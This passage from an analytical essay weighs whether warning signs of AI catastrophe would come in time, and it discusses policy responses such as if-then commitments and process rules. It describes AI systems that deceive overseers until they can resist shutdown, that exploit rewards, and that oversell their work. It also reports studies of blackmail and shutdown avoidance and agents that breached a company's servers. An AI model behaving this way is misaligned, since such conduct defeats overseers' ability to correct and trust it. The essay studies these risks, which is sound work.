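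These answers are much less reliable as predictions of how people will behave. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of growing political attention to AI. Answers also depended on how long people thought. Concerned participants' median estimate of catastrophe after two escalating disasters was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour, with individual answers after the hour ranging from 6% to 90%.

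Each group had only eleven people, so much of the ranking of cruxes could be due to chance. The researchers also asked about each question separately, so the study can't show how forecasts would change if several surprising things happened together. A METR finding, a shutdown and a large disaster together might change the sceptics' forecasts much more than their separate answers suggest.

FRI could check the answers by asking the same 22 people again, now that some of the events they considered may have happened. Nobody else can do this, because the published report uses aliases.

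## Why a signal for AI risk might come too late or not at all

Forecasters can say in advance which observations would change their minds, but this only helps if the observations arrive while people can still act. People who worry about AI give several reasons to doubt that the observations will arrive in time. A dangerous system might hide its intentions, or do no harm until it is capable of doing a great deal. The evidence might build up so gradually that no single event stands out. Even if everyone sees the danger, they might carry on because they fear losing a race.

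### A system that behaves well until it can win

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the first possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The abridged excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* presents a scenario in which a driverless truck crashes into traffic and a military drone fires at civilians. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude from good data that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is." Researchers then test a far more capable system in isolation, see it behave perfectly, and release it.

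Bostrom describes a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak, then pursues its own goals without warning once it is strong enough. For this to happen, its goals must differ from what people want, and it must be able to behave well until nobody can stop it. If both conditions hold, good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, because the system would pass the same tests as a safe one.

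The system doesn't have to plan this from the start. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy, and for years it does so by being helpful and making money. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then, it has no hidden plan for a test to find.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) disputed Bostrom's case in a review of the book *Superintelligence*. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) set out his objection to the treacherous turn in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* and named it the "sordid stumble". An AI with bad values has to learn which behaviour people dislike and how to fake the behaviour they want. Goertzel thinks it would probably do something obviously wrong before it had learned both, because keeping up a deception is hard and people would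 still be smarter than the AI at that stage. Baum and colleagues add that whether people notice also depends on how hard they look.

So far, AI systems have misbehaved in ways people could see. In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that fears of AI deceiving people and avoiding shutdown would matter only "in a fantasy world". Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* (2025) describes a series of studies that found both behaviours in large models. In 2026 Anthropic tested current models in simulated workplaces and again found behaviour that would be harmful in a real one. Models also misbehave in ordinary work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that they oversell what they have done, though it draws mostly on very difficult tasks, where overselling is probably more common. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote down that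 they were breaking the rules.

This is good evidence for Goertzel's view of today's systems. It is less reassuring about later systems, because developers respond to each failure by changing the training. For example, Anthropic reports substantial progress on its earlier blackmail tests. The newer models may be less inclined to blackmail people, or better at recognising the test.

Passing a safety test is also much weaker evidence of safety on the twentieth attempt than on the first. If the test misses 5% of dangerous systems, a developer who keeps retraining with a method that can't produce a safe system still has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass in 20 independent attempts.

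Others reject Bostrom's premise. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, David Wheaton considers AI that deliberately cooperates during training in order to pursue other goals later, and he puts the chance of this at under 1% unless something unusual encourages it. He leaves out systems that learn to exploit whatever earns them a reward, which could also mislead people. A chatbot trained on customers' ratings may learn to give convincing answers rather than correct ones, without ever telling a clumsy lie that gives it away.

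### Harm that starts at a threshold

A system may also be harmless until it crosses some limit, with no deception involved. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, explains how this could happen. An AI gets more of what it wants by trading and cooperating with people until it is capable enough to take what it wants by force and resist being shut down.

Misuse can have a threshold too. Take an attack with 20 steps, all of which have to succeed, and assume that the steps are independent and the attacker gets one try at each:

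| Success rate at each step | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Someone who counted only successful attacks would see almost none while AI's success rate at each step of an attack rose from 50% to 80%, and would then see a rapid increase. Antarctic ozone loss may have followed a similar pattern, since chlorine levels more than tripled before the loss became obvious.

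Even if the harm appears only past a threshold, researchers can measure the success rate at each step of an attack long before anyone completes it, just as chemists measured CFCs in the air before the ozone hole appeared. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has argued that AI will provide early warnings of this kind, which he calls "canaries" after the birds that miners used to detect gas. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, points out that canaries help only if they collapse well before human-level AI arrives.

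People also have to know which warning signs to watch for. Experts can list most of the steps involved in hacking and building biological weapons, so the threshold argument is fairly weak for those risks. It is much stronger for loss of control, because nobody has a theory of which abilities, at which levels, would make an AI system impossible to stop.

### No fire alarm

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that the evidence would never become clear enough for people to agree that AGI was close.

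He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students in groups of three completed a questionnaire while smoke filled the room, and five of the eight groups neither reacted nor reported it. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

Yudkowsky thinks people stayed because they didn't want to look panicky. In his view, visible smoke is a more reliable sign of fire than an alarm is. But an alarm gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for going.

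Yudkowsky expects AI to produce only ambiguous signs of danger. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it showed progress in AI, but it also showed that chess was easier for a machine than people had thought. A sceptic can say the same about each new achievement. Experts also don't reliably see breakthroughs coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel that considered AGI distant to name the least impressive thing that AI surely couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two people gave tentative answers.

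He argued that after each advance, nobody would know how many more were needed, so people would remain about as uncertain as before until very near the end. They could get used to one surprising result after another without ever deciding that it was time to act. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his conclusion that people who don't act while still uncertain will wait "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

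Katja Grace (2021), of AI Impacts, examined the comparison with real alarms. According to a summary in *Beyond fire alarms*, she found that people often ignore them, and in one experiment participants kept filling in questionnaires while an alarm rang. She agrees that people tend to be less cautious when others are watching, but doubts that embarrassment fully explains this. If alarms matter less than Yudkowsky thought, people might act on AI without one, but they might also ignore one.

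The events of 2026 count against part of Yudkowsky's essay. After the Hugging Face breach, members of both parties introduced a bill on shutting down rogue AI, senators held a hearing, and OpenAI itself used the term "warning shot". Anyone who raised the subject in Congress that autumn had little reason to fear looking foolish. But the evidence remained open to dispute, as Yudkowsky had predicted, because people could still see the breach as either a loss of control or a badly guarded test. The concern may also fade. Among people who had been through Hurricane Ian, support for climate measures returned to normal within six months.

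Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become blatant very shortly before the end. A supporter could therefore say that the concern of 2026 fits the essay and that the end is close. Nobody can test that reply unless the supporter says how close.

### Why a warning shot might not slow a race

A signal could be perfectly clear and still change nothing. The finance researcher David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals who each decide whether to deploy AGI first. If the winner takes everything, their expected payoffs are:

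leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = −(1 − π)D

V is the value of the prize, π is the chance that the AGI is safe, D is what a catastrophe would cost each side, and I is the leader's investment. A catastrophe hurts both sides equally, so the term with D appears in both lines. Subtracting the second line from the first removes it:

advantage of leading = πV − I

Suppose the prize is worth 20, the investment costs 10, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each side 100. The leader expects −14 and the follower −20. Both expect to lose, but leading is better by 6. If a warning shot then persuades both sides that a catastrophe would cost 1,000, the leader expects −194 and the follower −200, so leading is still better by 6. Rivals who deploy despite an expected loss are in what Tan calls the "suicide region", which grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

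The warning shot could even speed up the race to AGI by making each side more afraid of a catastrophe. If each side thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, it will believe that letting the rival go first adds to the danger. The more it fears a catastrophe, the more reason it then has to hurry. When the loss from a catastrophe rises from 100 to 1,000, the advantage of leading rises from 16 to 106.

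Tan concludes that a warning shot will slow the race only if it leads people to change the payoffs, for example by penalizing the leader for deploying without a safety certificate or by guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize.

The result depends on strong assumptions, including that holding back gains nothing because the rival will deploy anyway with the same chance of disaster. If both sides waited, they would have more time for safety research, which raises π in Tan's model, but neither can count on the other to wait. Tan discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) with a more hopeful result. In that model, the rivals choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and cooperation can last if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Which model fits better depends largely on whether rivals can still make agreements and check that the other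 side is keeping them.

The winner-takes-all assumption matters just as much. If the follower received half the prize, neither side would have any reason to rush. Today's market doesn't look like Tan's race, because several companies sell models of similar ability, but he expects the first side to build AGI to gain lasting dominance.

Tan also treats a warning shot mainly as evidence of how bad a catastrophe would be, but an accident also changes estimates of how likely one is. In the example, if both sides' confidence in safety falls from 80% to 40%, leading becomes worth 2 less than following, so neither side wants to go first. A prize worth more than 25 would restore the incentive to lead. The model therefore supports a narrower claim than Tan's, which is that fear of a larger disaster won't stop the race by itself, but doubt about whether the technology works as intended might.

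OpenAI paused some of its training after the breach without waiting for its rivals to do the same. This is some evidence that AI companies are not purely racing each other, but a two-week pause is too short to show what OpenAI would do if pausing meant losing its position.

### Counting the delay in doublings

Even if people notice a signal and want to act on it, they need time to detect the change, attribute it to a cause, agree on a response and wait for the response to take effect. In the three historical cases, these delays ranged from days to decades:

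| Delay | Ozone hole | Global warming | COVID-19 in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, from the first change | About 10 years (mid-1970s to 1985) | About 10 years (1978 to Hansen's 1988 testimony), longer for most specialists | At least 9 days (17 to 26 February 2020) |
| Attribution, from detection | 3 years | 13 years, to the IPCC's 2001 report | Almost none |
| Agreement, from detection | 2 years, to the Montreal Protocol | 9 years, to the Kyoto Protocol | 18 days, to widespread controls |
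| Effect, from agreement | 8 years to end CFC production in developed countries, decades for the ozone to recover | The planet is still warming | About 3 weeks before deaths reflect fewer infections |

The start dates come from later reconstructions, because nobody knew at the time that the change had begun. The delays also overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the total.

Detecting and attributing the Hugging Face breach took about nine days in total, but eleven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure there was still almost no legally binding response.

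That delay matters more when the technology improves quickly. If a measured capability doubles every four months, close to recent estimates for METR's time horizon, and a law takes 18 months to pass, the capability doubles 4.5 times in the meantime:

2^(18 ÷ 4) = 2^4.5 ≈ 23

If an AI capability doubled every four months and a law took 18 months to pass, AI systems would be about 23 times as capable by that measure when the law arrived as when legislators started work. At the pace of the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed 28 months after the British ozone paper, the capability would grow 128-fold. At the pace of the American response to COVID-19, it would grow only 1.1-fold. If the capability instead doubled every seven months, as METR's time horizon did over the longer period since 2019, it would grow about sixfold in 18 months.

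This calculation measures capability, not danger. An AI system that can complete tasks 23 times as long isn't 23 times as likely to cause a catastrophe. The danger might hardly change if the new ability is mostly useful for office work or if safeguards also improve. It might rise far more than 23-fold if the system crosses a threshold like the one in the 20-step attack. Legislators can infer that the systems they regulate will probably be very different from the ones they heard about at the hearing, but not how much lead time is left.

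### When silence is evidence of safety

All of these arguments look weaker if AI can cause a catastrophe only after hospitals, banks, armies and power companies have come to depend on it. These institutions adopt new technology slowly because they run trials, negotiate contracts, retrain staff and worry about lawsuits. A dangerous system would have many chances to fail in public while people could still go back to their old methods. It would be very hard for it to behave well in thousands of different workplaces for years and then fail everywhere at once.

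If this is right, many signals will appear early, and their absence is evidence of safety. A worried person can't dismiss that evidence by saying that absence of evidence proves nothing.

Take someone who puts the probability that the warning is right at 20%. Ten years of widespread use then pass without a serious accident. If the warning is wrong, suppose that the chance of such a quiet decade is 90%, so the likelihood ratio is the chance of silence if the warning is right, divided by 0.9. How far the person should move depends on how they think a catastrophe would come about:

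| How the catastrophe would come about | Chance of silence if the warning is right | Likelihood ratio | Probability after ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly, through institutions | 10% | 0.11 | About 3% |
| Suddenly, from a system that hides its intentions | 85% | 0.94 | About 19% |
| Either way, with equal probability | 47.5% | 0.53 | About 12% |

Baum and colleagues recommend this kind of weighting for observers who can't decide between Bostrom and Goertzel. In the last row, the quiet decade lowers the estimated risk by nearly half. But about nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from systems that hide their intentions, and more quiet years would lower that part very slowly.

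The absence of warning signs is evidence of safety only if people were looking for them and the danger could already have produced them. In the US in February 2020, for example, people mostly weren't looking for COVID-19. The lack of AI disasters in 2015 is almost no evidence about the safety of 2026 systems, which are very different. It would be much stronger evidence if AI agents ran power grids for a decade and independent investigators with full access to the records found no serious failures.

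Anyone reassured by the absence of serious accidents has to be alarmed if one happens. On the slow account in the table, a serious accident is nine times as likely if the warning is right, so it should raise the probability that the warning is right from 20% to about 69%. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as serious, to prevent arguments afterwards. The breach at Hugging Face probably wouldn't qualify, since it did little damage. But it fits the slow account poorly, because the agents got into another company's servers before any hospital, bank or power company had adopted them.

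## What can be decided before a signal arrives

A government that waits for a clearer signal has also made a decision. Waiting can do little harm or a great deal, depending largely on how likely the signal is to arrive early enough to act on.

### What waiting costs

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a hazard is real. If it is real and nobody prevents it, the loss is 100. Prevention always works and costs 2, now or later. If the hazard is real, a signal arrives in time with probability *q*, and people who wait pay for prevention only if they see it.

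Acting now costs 2. The average cost of waiting is

0.05 × (q × 2 + (1 − q) × 100)

The expected loss from waiting is 0.59 if q is 0.9, which makes waiting clearly better, but it rises to 3.53 if q is 0.3, which makes acting now better. The two choices have the same expected loss when q is about 0.61, so someone who sees only an even chance of a timely signal should act now, even though they are 95% sure there is no hazard.

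The break-even point moves a lot with the probability of the hazard:

| Probability that the hazard is real | Act now if the chance of a timely signal is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | Never worth it |
| 3% | 34% |
| 5% | 61% |
| 20% | 92% |

For a sceptic who puts the risk at 1%, prevention costs more than the average loss from doing nothing, so it doesn't matter how late the signal comes. But if prevention cost 0.5 instead of 2, even this sceptic should act now when q is below about 50%. People who disagree about the risk will find it much easier to agree on cheap precautions.

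Some people reject the 5% itself. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think it isn't meaningful to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. That is a reasonable objection to any precise figure, but a government still has to act or wait. If q is 0.3, waiting is better only when the probability is below 2.8%, so a government that waits is acting as if it believed the probability was that low. Amodei (2026) objects in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to treating the risk as fixed, because he thinks its size depends on how people build and govern AI.

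The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If a harmless technology has a 10% chance of causing a false alarm, waiting costs 0.19 more, because people sometimes pay for prevention they don't need. The calculation also omits partial measures, although governments can usually buy some protection now and more later.

The most important omission is the possibility that nobody yet knows which remedy works. Suppose today's remedy has only a 50% chance of working, but people who see a signal will know the right one and can still pay for it. Acting now is better only if q is below about 0.20. Uncertainty about the remedy is a much better argument for waiting than the claim that the hazard is unlikely.

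### Choices that people can't undo

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who expect to learn more should give extra weight to keeping their options open. Economists call this the *irreversibility effect*.

Suppose a dam would bring a benefit of 10 but permanently flood a valley. There is a 30% chance that the valley will turn out to be worth 30 and a 70% chance that it will be worth nothing. On average the valley is worth 9, so the dam looks slightly better. But if people wait a year and find out, they can keep the valley when it is valuable and build the dam when it isn't:

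0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16

Waiting is worth 6 more than building now, minus whatever the year's delay costs.

An AI company has a similar choice when deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works. Once they are published, anyone can copy them, and the company can't take them back if somebody later discovers a danger. If it keeps them private for another year, it can still publish them then.

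In 1996 the economist Charles Kolstad pointed out that spending on precaution can be irreversible too. A power company that buys pollution-control equipment can't recover the cost if the pollution proves harmless, so the prospect of learning more can be a reason to spend less now. Rules can also be hard to undo. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work.

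Permanent loss of control over AI would be far worse than a wasted investment. But a long delay could also do permanent harm, for example to patients who die before AI helps find a treatment. Where both harms matter, there is a good case for measures that are easy to cancel, such as a restriction that expires after two years unless legislators renew it.

### The precautionary principle and its critics

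Under the *precautionary principle*, governments don't need proof of harm before they act. They adopted a version of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, they would not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures".

Morris argues in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* that governments had already applied the precautionary principle to the ozone layer. The early action against CFC spray cans was an easy case. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration, described it as "negligible benefit measured against possible catastrophic risk". AI is a harder case because few people would describe its benefits as negligible.

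The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* makes a broader case from a century of hazards, including asbestos. It separates three things that people often call uncertainty:

- *Risk*, where people know both the possible harm and its probability.
- *Uncertainty*, where they know the possible harm but not its probability.
- *Ignorance*, where nobody has thought of the harm, as with CFCs and ozone before 1974.

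Regulators can take precautions even before they know what harm to expect. The agency suggests predicting harm from properties such as how long a substance persists in the environment, which could have drawn attention to CFCs before anyone knew what they did to ozone. Similarly, under Stuart Russell's proposal to withdraw any AI system that copies itself, regulators could act on the copying they observed without first proving that it would lead to a catastrophe.

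The agency also treats the required level of proof as a political choice. It can range from "reasonable grounds for concern" to the criminal courts' "beyond reasonable doubt", and should depend on the possible harm, the benefits, the alternatives, and the consequences of being wrong in either direction. That is sensible, but the case histories can't show how often precaution is worthwhile. Most of them involve hazards that did serious damage, and a fair test would also need warnings that were not followed by harm. The agency acknowledges that too much precaution deprives society of innovations and scientific research.

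The legal scholar Cass Sunstein went further in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. He argued that a strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because precautions create risks of their own. Strict drug approval, for example, protects patients from side effects but delays drugs that would save lives. If governments must avoid every serious risk, they can neither approve the drug nor withhold it. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

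A pause in AI development has the same problem, since it might prevent a catastrophe but might also delay medical research or let a less careful developer take the lead. The Rio wording partly avoids Sunstein's objection by requiring measures to be cost-effective. But governments then have to compare costs and benefits, and the principle adds only the advice not to wait for certainty. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophic risks.

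### If-then commitments and the pledge to pause

If-then commitments are an attempt to avoid taking precautions too early. In the general form given by Karnofsky (2024), a company commits to having certain protections in place if an AI model has a certain capability, and to delaying deployment if needed. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents this as a way to prepare for dangers that models don't yet pose, without slowing the technology unnecessarily.

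These commitments use a test result as the signal, so they fail if the result is ambiguous or if the company running the test would rather not know the result. DuPont's pledge to stop making CFCs did not specify a test.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind for advanced AI in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause, but Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026.

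Anthropic (2026) says the old policy led it to build better safeguards. In May 2025 it introduced stronger protections against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, including filters that block dangerous content. It did so as a precaution, without being sure that its models had passed the relevant threshold.

Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly didn't happen. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the results came in.

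Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research could have the same problem. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one way to reach the threshold is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times, but the margin of error is too wide to determine whether the company has passed two, and the policy may not measure progress exactly as METR does.

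Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge was competition. It argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

The pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that an escape clause let Anthropic reduce its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They already doubted that the company would ever pause. But they think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the risk serious, and that a published report in which the company admits a high risk but defends releasing the model won't get the same reaction. This seems right, since a pause would cost the company much more money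 than a report.

The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but he prefers that it do so openly rather than silently. The new policy relies on regular risk reports and on public goals that Anthropic grades itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of these goals in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters.

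*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, makes the more radical argument that companies should pause now because AI has already done things that people in 2020 might have named as reasons to pause, such as appearing to deceive its developers. People do get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. But it is easy to choose triggers after learning which ones AI has met, so commitments need to be written down beforehand.

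So far, if-then commitments have worked where the protection was a small enough burden to adopt without a clear signal. No company has yet shown that such a commitment can make it accept a large competitive loss. A company can also slow down without such a commitment. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks and said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

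### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the *evidence dilemma*. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly. Policymakers may choose ineffective or harmful measures if they act on weak evidence, but they may leave society exposed if they wait for more.

In 2024 several members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, opposed a California AI safety bill, SB 1047, partly because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a technology investor, argued that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

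Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more moderate position the same year. They wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, which leaves room to adopt cheaper, more flexible policies on weaker evidence. The earlier calculation supports the cheaper, more flexible policies if nobody knows which remedy works.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also tend to study effects that are easy to measure, and much of their funding comes from the industry. A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

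They also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, and object that five of the Bommasani paper's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to AI businesses. The five should have disclosed those ties, but the ties don't make the paper's argument wrong. The comparison with tobacco is also weak evidence, because an industry would probably ask for more proof whether or not its product was dangerous.

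The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Bommasani's group also called for incident reporting and testing, though it didn't say what regulators should do about either. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether to impose costly restrictions before the evidence is clear.

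### Laws that bring evidence forward

Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures that governments could adopt without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. The measures include registering the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine as of February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

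California, New York and the EU have since gone further and begun to require developers of the most advanced AI to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of points that AI researchers from around the world agree on, also calls on policymakers to set up reporting systems that produce more evidence.

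Such laws raise q in the earlier calculation. If a government is going to wait anyway, each increase of ten percentage points in q saves 0.49 on average. A law that raised q from 0.3 to 0.6 would therefore be worth up to 1.47, almost three-quarters of the cost of prevention.

Making the records compulsory matters because companies have a reason not to keep them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that if an engineer reports a design problem by email, an opposing lawyer could later show the email to a jury. A company that must assess its risks can't avoid creating such evidence by writing nothing down. Courts could also compare its records with those of its competitors, which would give each company a reason to be at least as careful as the rest.

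These laws rely on the danger leaving traces before it becomes a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach did leave traces, since OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. But if an AI system behaves well until nobody can stop it, developers may have nothing alarming to report. Reports also don't help much if legislators ignore them or companies remove the important parts.

Such laws face two common objections. The first is that they burden developers. Casper and colleagues consider the burden light because the largest companies have already promised to do much of the work, but this is less convincing for smaller companies, unless the law exempts them. The second is that reporting will lead to stricter rules. They answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. This is a good reply, although a frightened legislature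 can overreact to a true report.

### Response plans and resilience

A government can also decide in advance what it will do after a shock. The Bommasani group proposed a "blueprint" that would match possible developments, such as a new capability or a demonstrated harm, with suitable policies. Transformer noted that this closely resembles if-then commitments. The main difference is that governments would carry out the blueprint, so it could bind competitors too.

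Planning ahead shortens the time between detecting a problem and agreeing on a response. It may also make agreement easier, because nobody knows yet which company or country will be at fault. After an accident, those responsible have a strong reason to argue for weaker rules.

The plan will still go unused unless there is a shock that people recognise and attribute to AI. If an incident is unclear, people could argue about whether the plan applies. Suppose an AI system that manages hospital equipment harms patients at several hospitals. Investigators might at first blame a power failure at one hospital and a software update at another. By the time they found the common cause, the public might have lost interest. The plan would therefore need to specify who investigates, how quickly, and what happens once they reach a conclusion.

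Narayanan and Kapoor favour *resilience*, which means helping society withstand and recover from harm instead of trying to prevent dangerous AI from existing. The Mexican water utility that changed its default passwords stopped an AI-assisted attack without anyone having to restrict the AI. Controls on the chemicals needed for a biological weapon work whether the attacker learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook.

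Resilience helps even if nobody can predict which AI system will be dangerous. If it reduced the loss in the earlier calculation from 100 to 30, waiting would cost only 1.08 even with q at 0.3, less than paying 2 for prevention. People could learn from each failure and repair the weaknesses it exposed.

Resilience depends on early harms being small enough to recover from, so it works well against most cyberattacks but poorly against permanent loss of control. It may still reduce the chance of such a loss, for example by making it harder for an AI system to break into other computers.

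### Acting without a warning shot

In August 2026 some people who worry about AI argued that governments can act once they understand the danger, without waiting for a disaster. They said that a single AI incident could kill everyone and that nothing guarantees a smaller one first. In their view, politicians could wait for a disaster before regulating most other dangers because their own lives weren't at stake, but would treat AI as they treat a possible war if they understood that it threatened them too.

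Supporters of this argument cite nuclear weapons. Governments understood how destructive the weapons would be before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament.

The example supports only part of the argument. Governments did act on physics alone, but they acted by building the bomb, partly because they feared an enemy would build it first. The disarmament talks began after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the two countries couldn't agree on terms. Physicists also had calculations that other physicists could check, whereas AI experts still disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely.

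The action against CFC spray cans is a better precedent. Morris describes how American consumers boycotted them in 1975, and the government ended their use years before anyone reported the ozone hole. But people could easily switch to other products, so this doesn't show that a government would give up something as valuable as advanced AI because of a theory.

Others replied that most people's beliefs are largely emotional and change in response to visceral events rather than abstract predictions. The boycott suggests this isn't always true, since nobody could see or feel the loss of ozone. But understanding can be hard to spread. Argument barely changed the views of the sceptical forecasters in the 2023 study, although it quickly changed those of many newcomers at Harvard.

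Some people who think the public needs something visceral say it doesn't have to be a real event. A detailed scenario, a film or a video game might make the danger vivid without anyone getting hurt, and could help people understand how a catastrophe might happen. But a skilled director could make an equally frightening film about a danger that doesn't exist, so the fear a film produces is not evidence that the warning is right.
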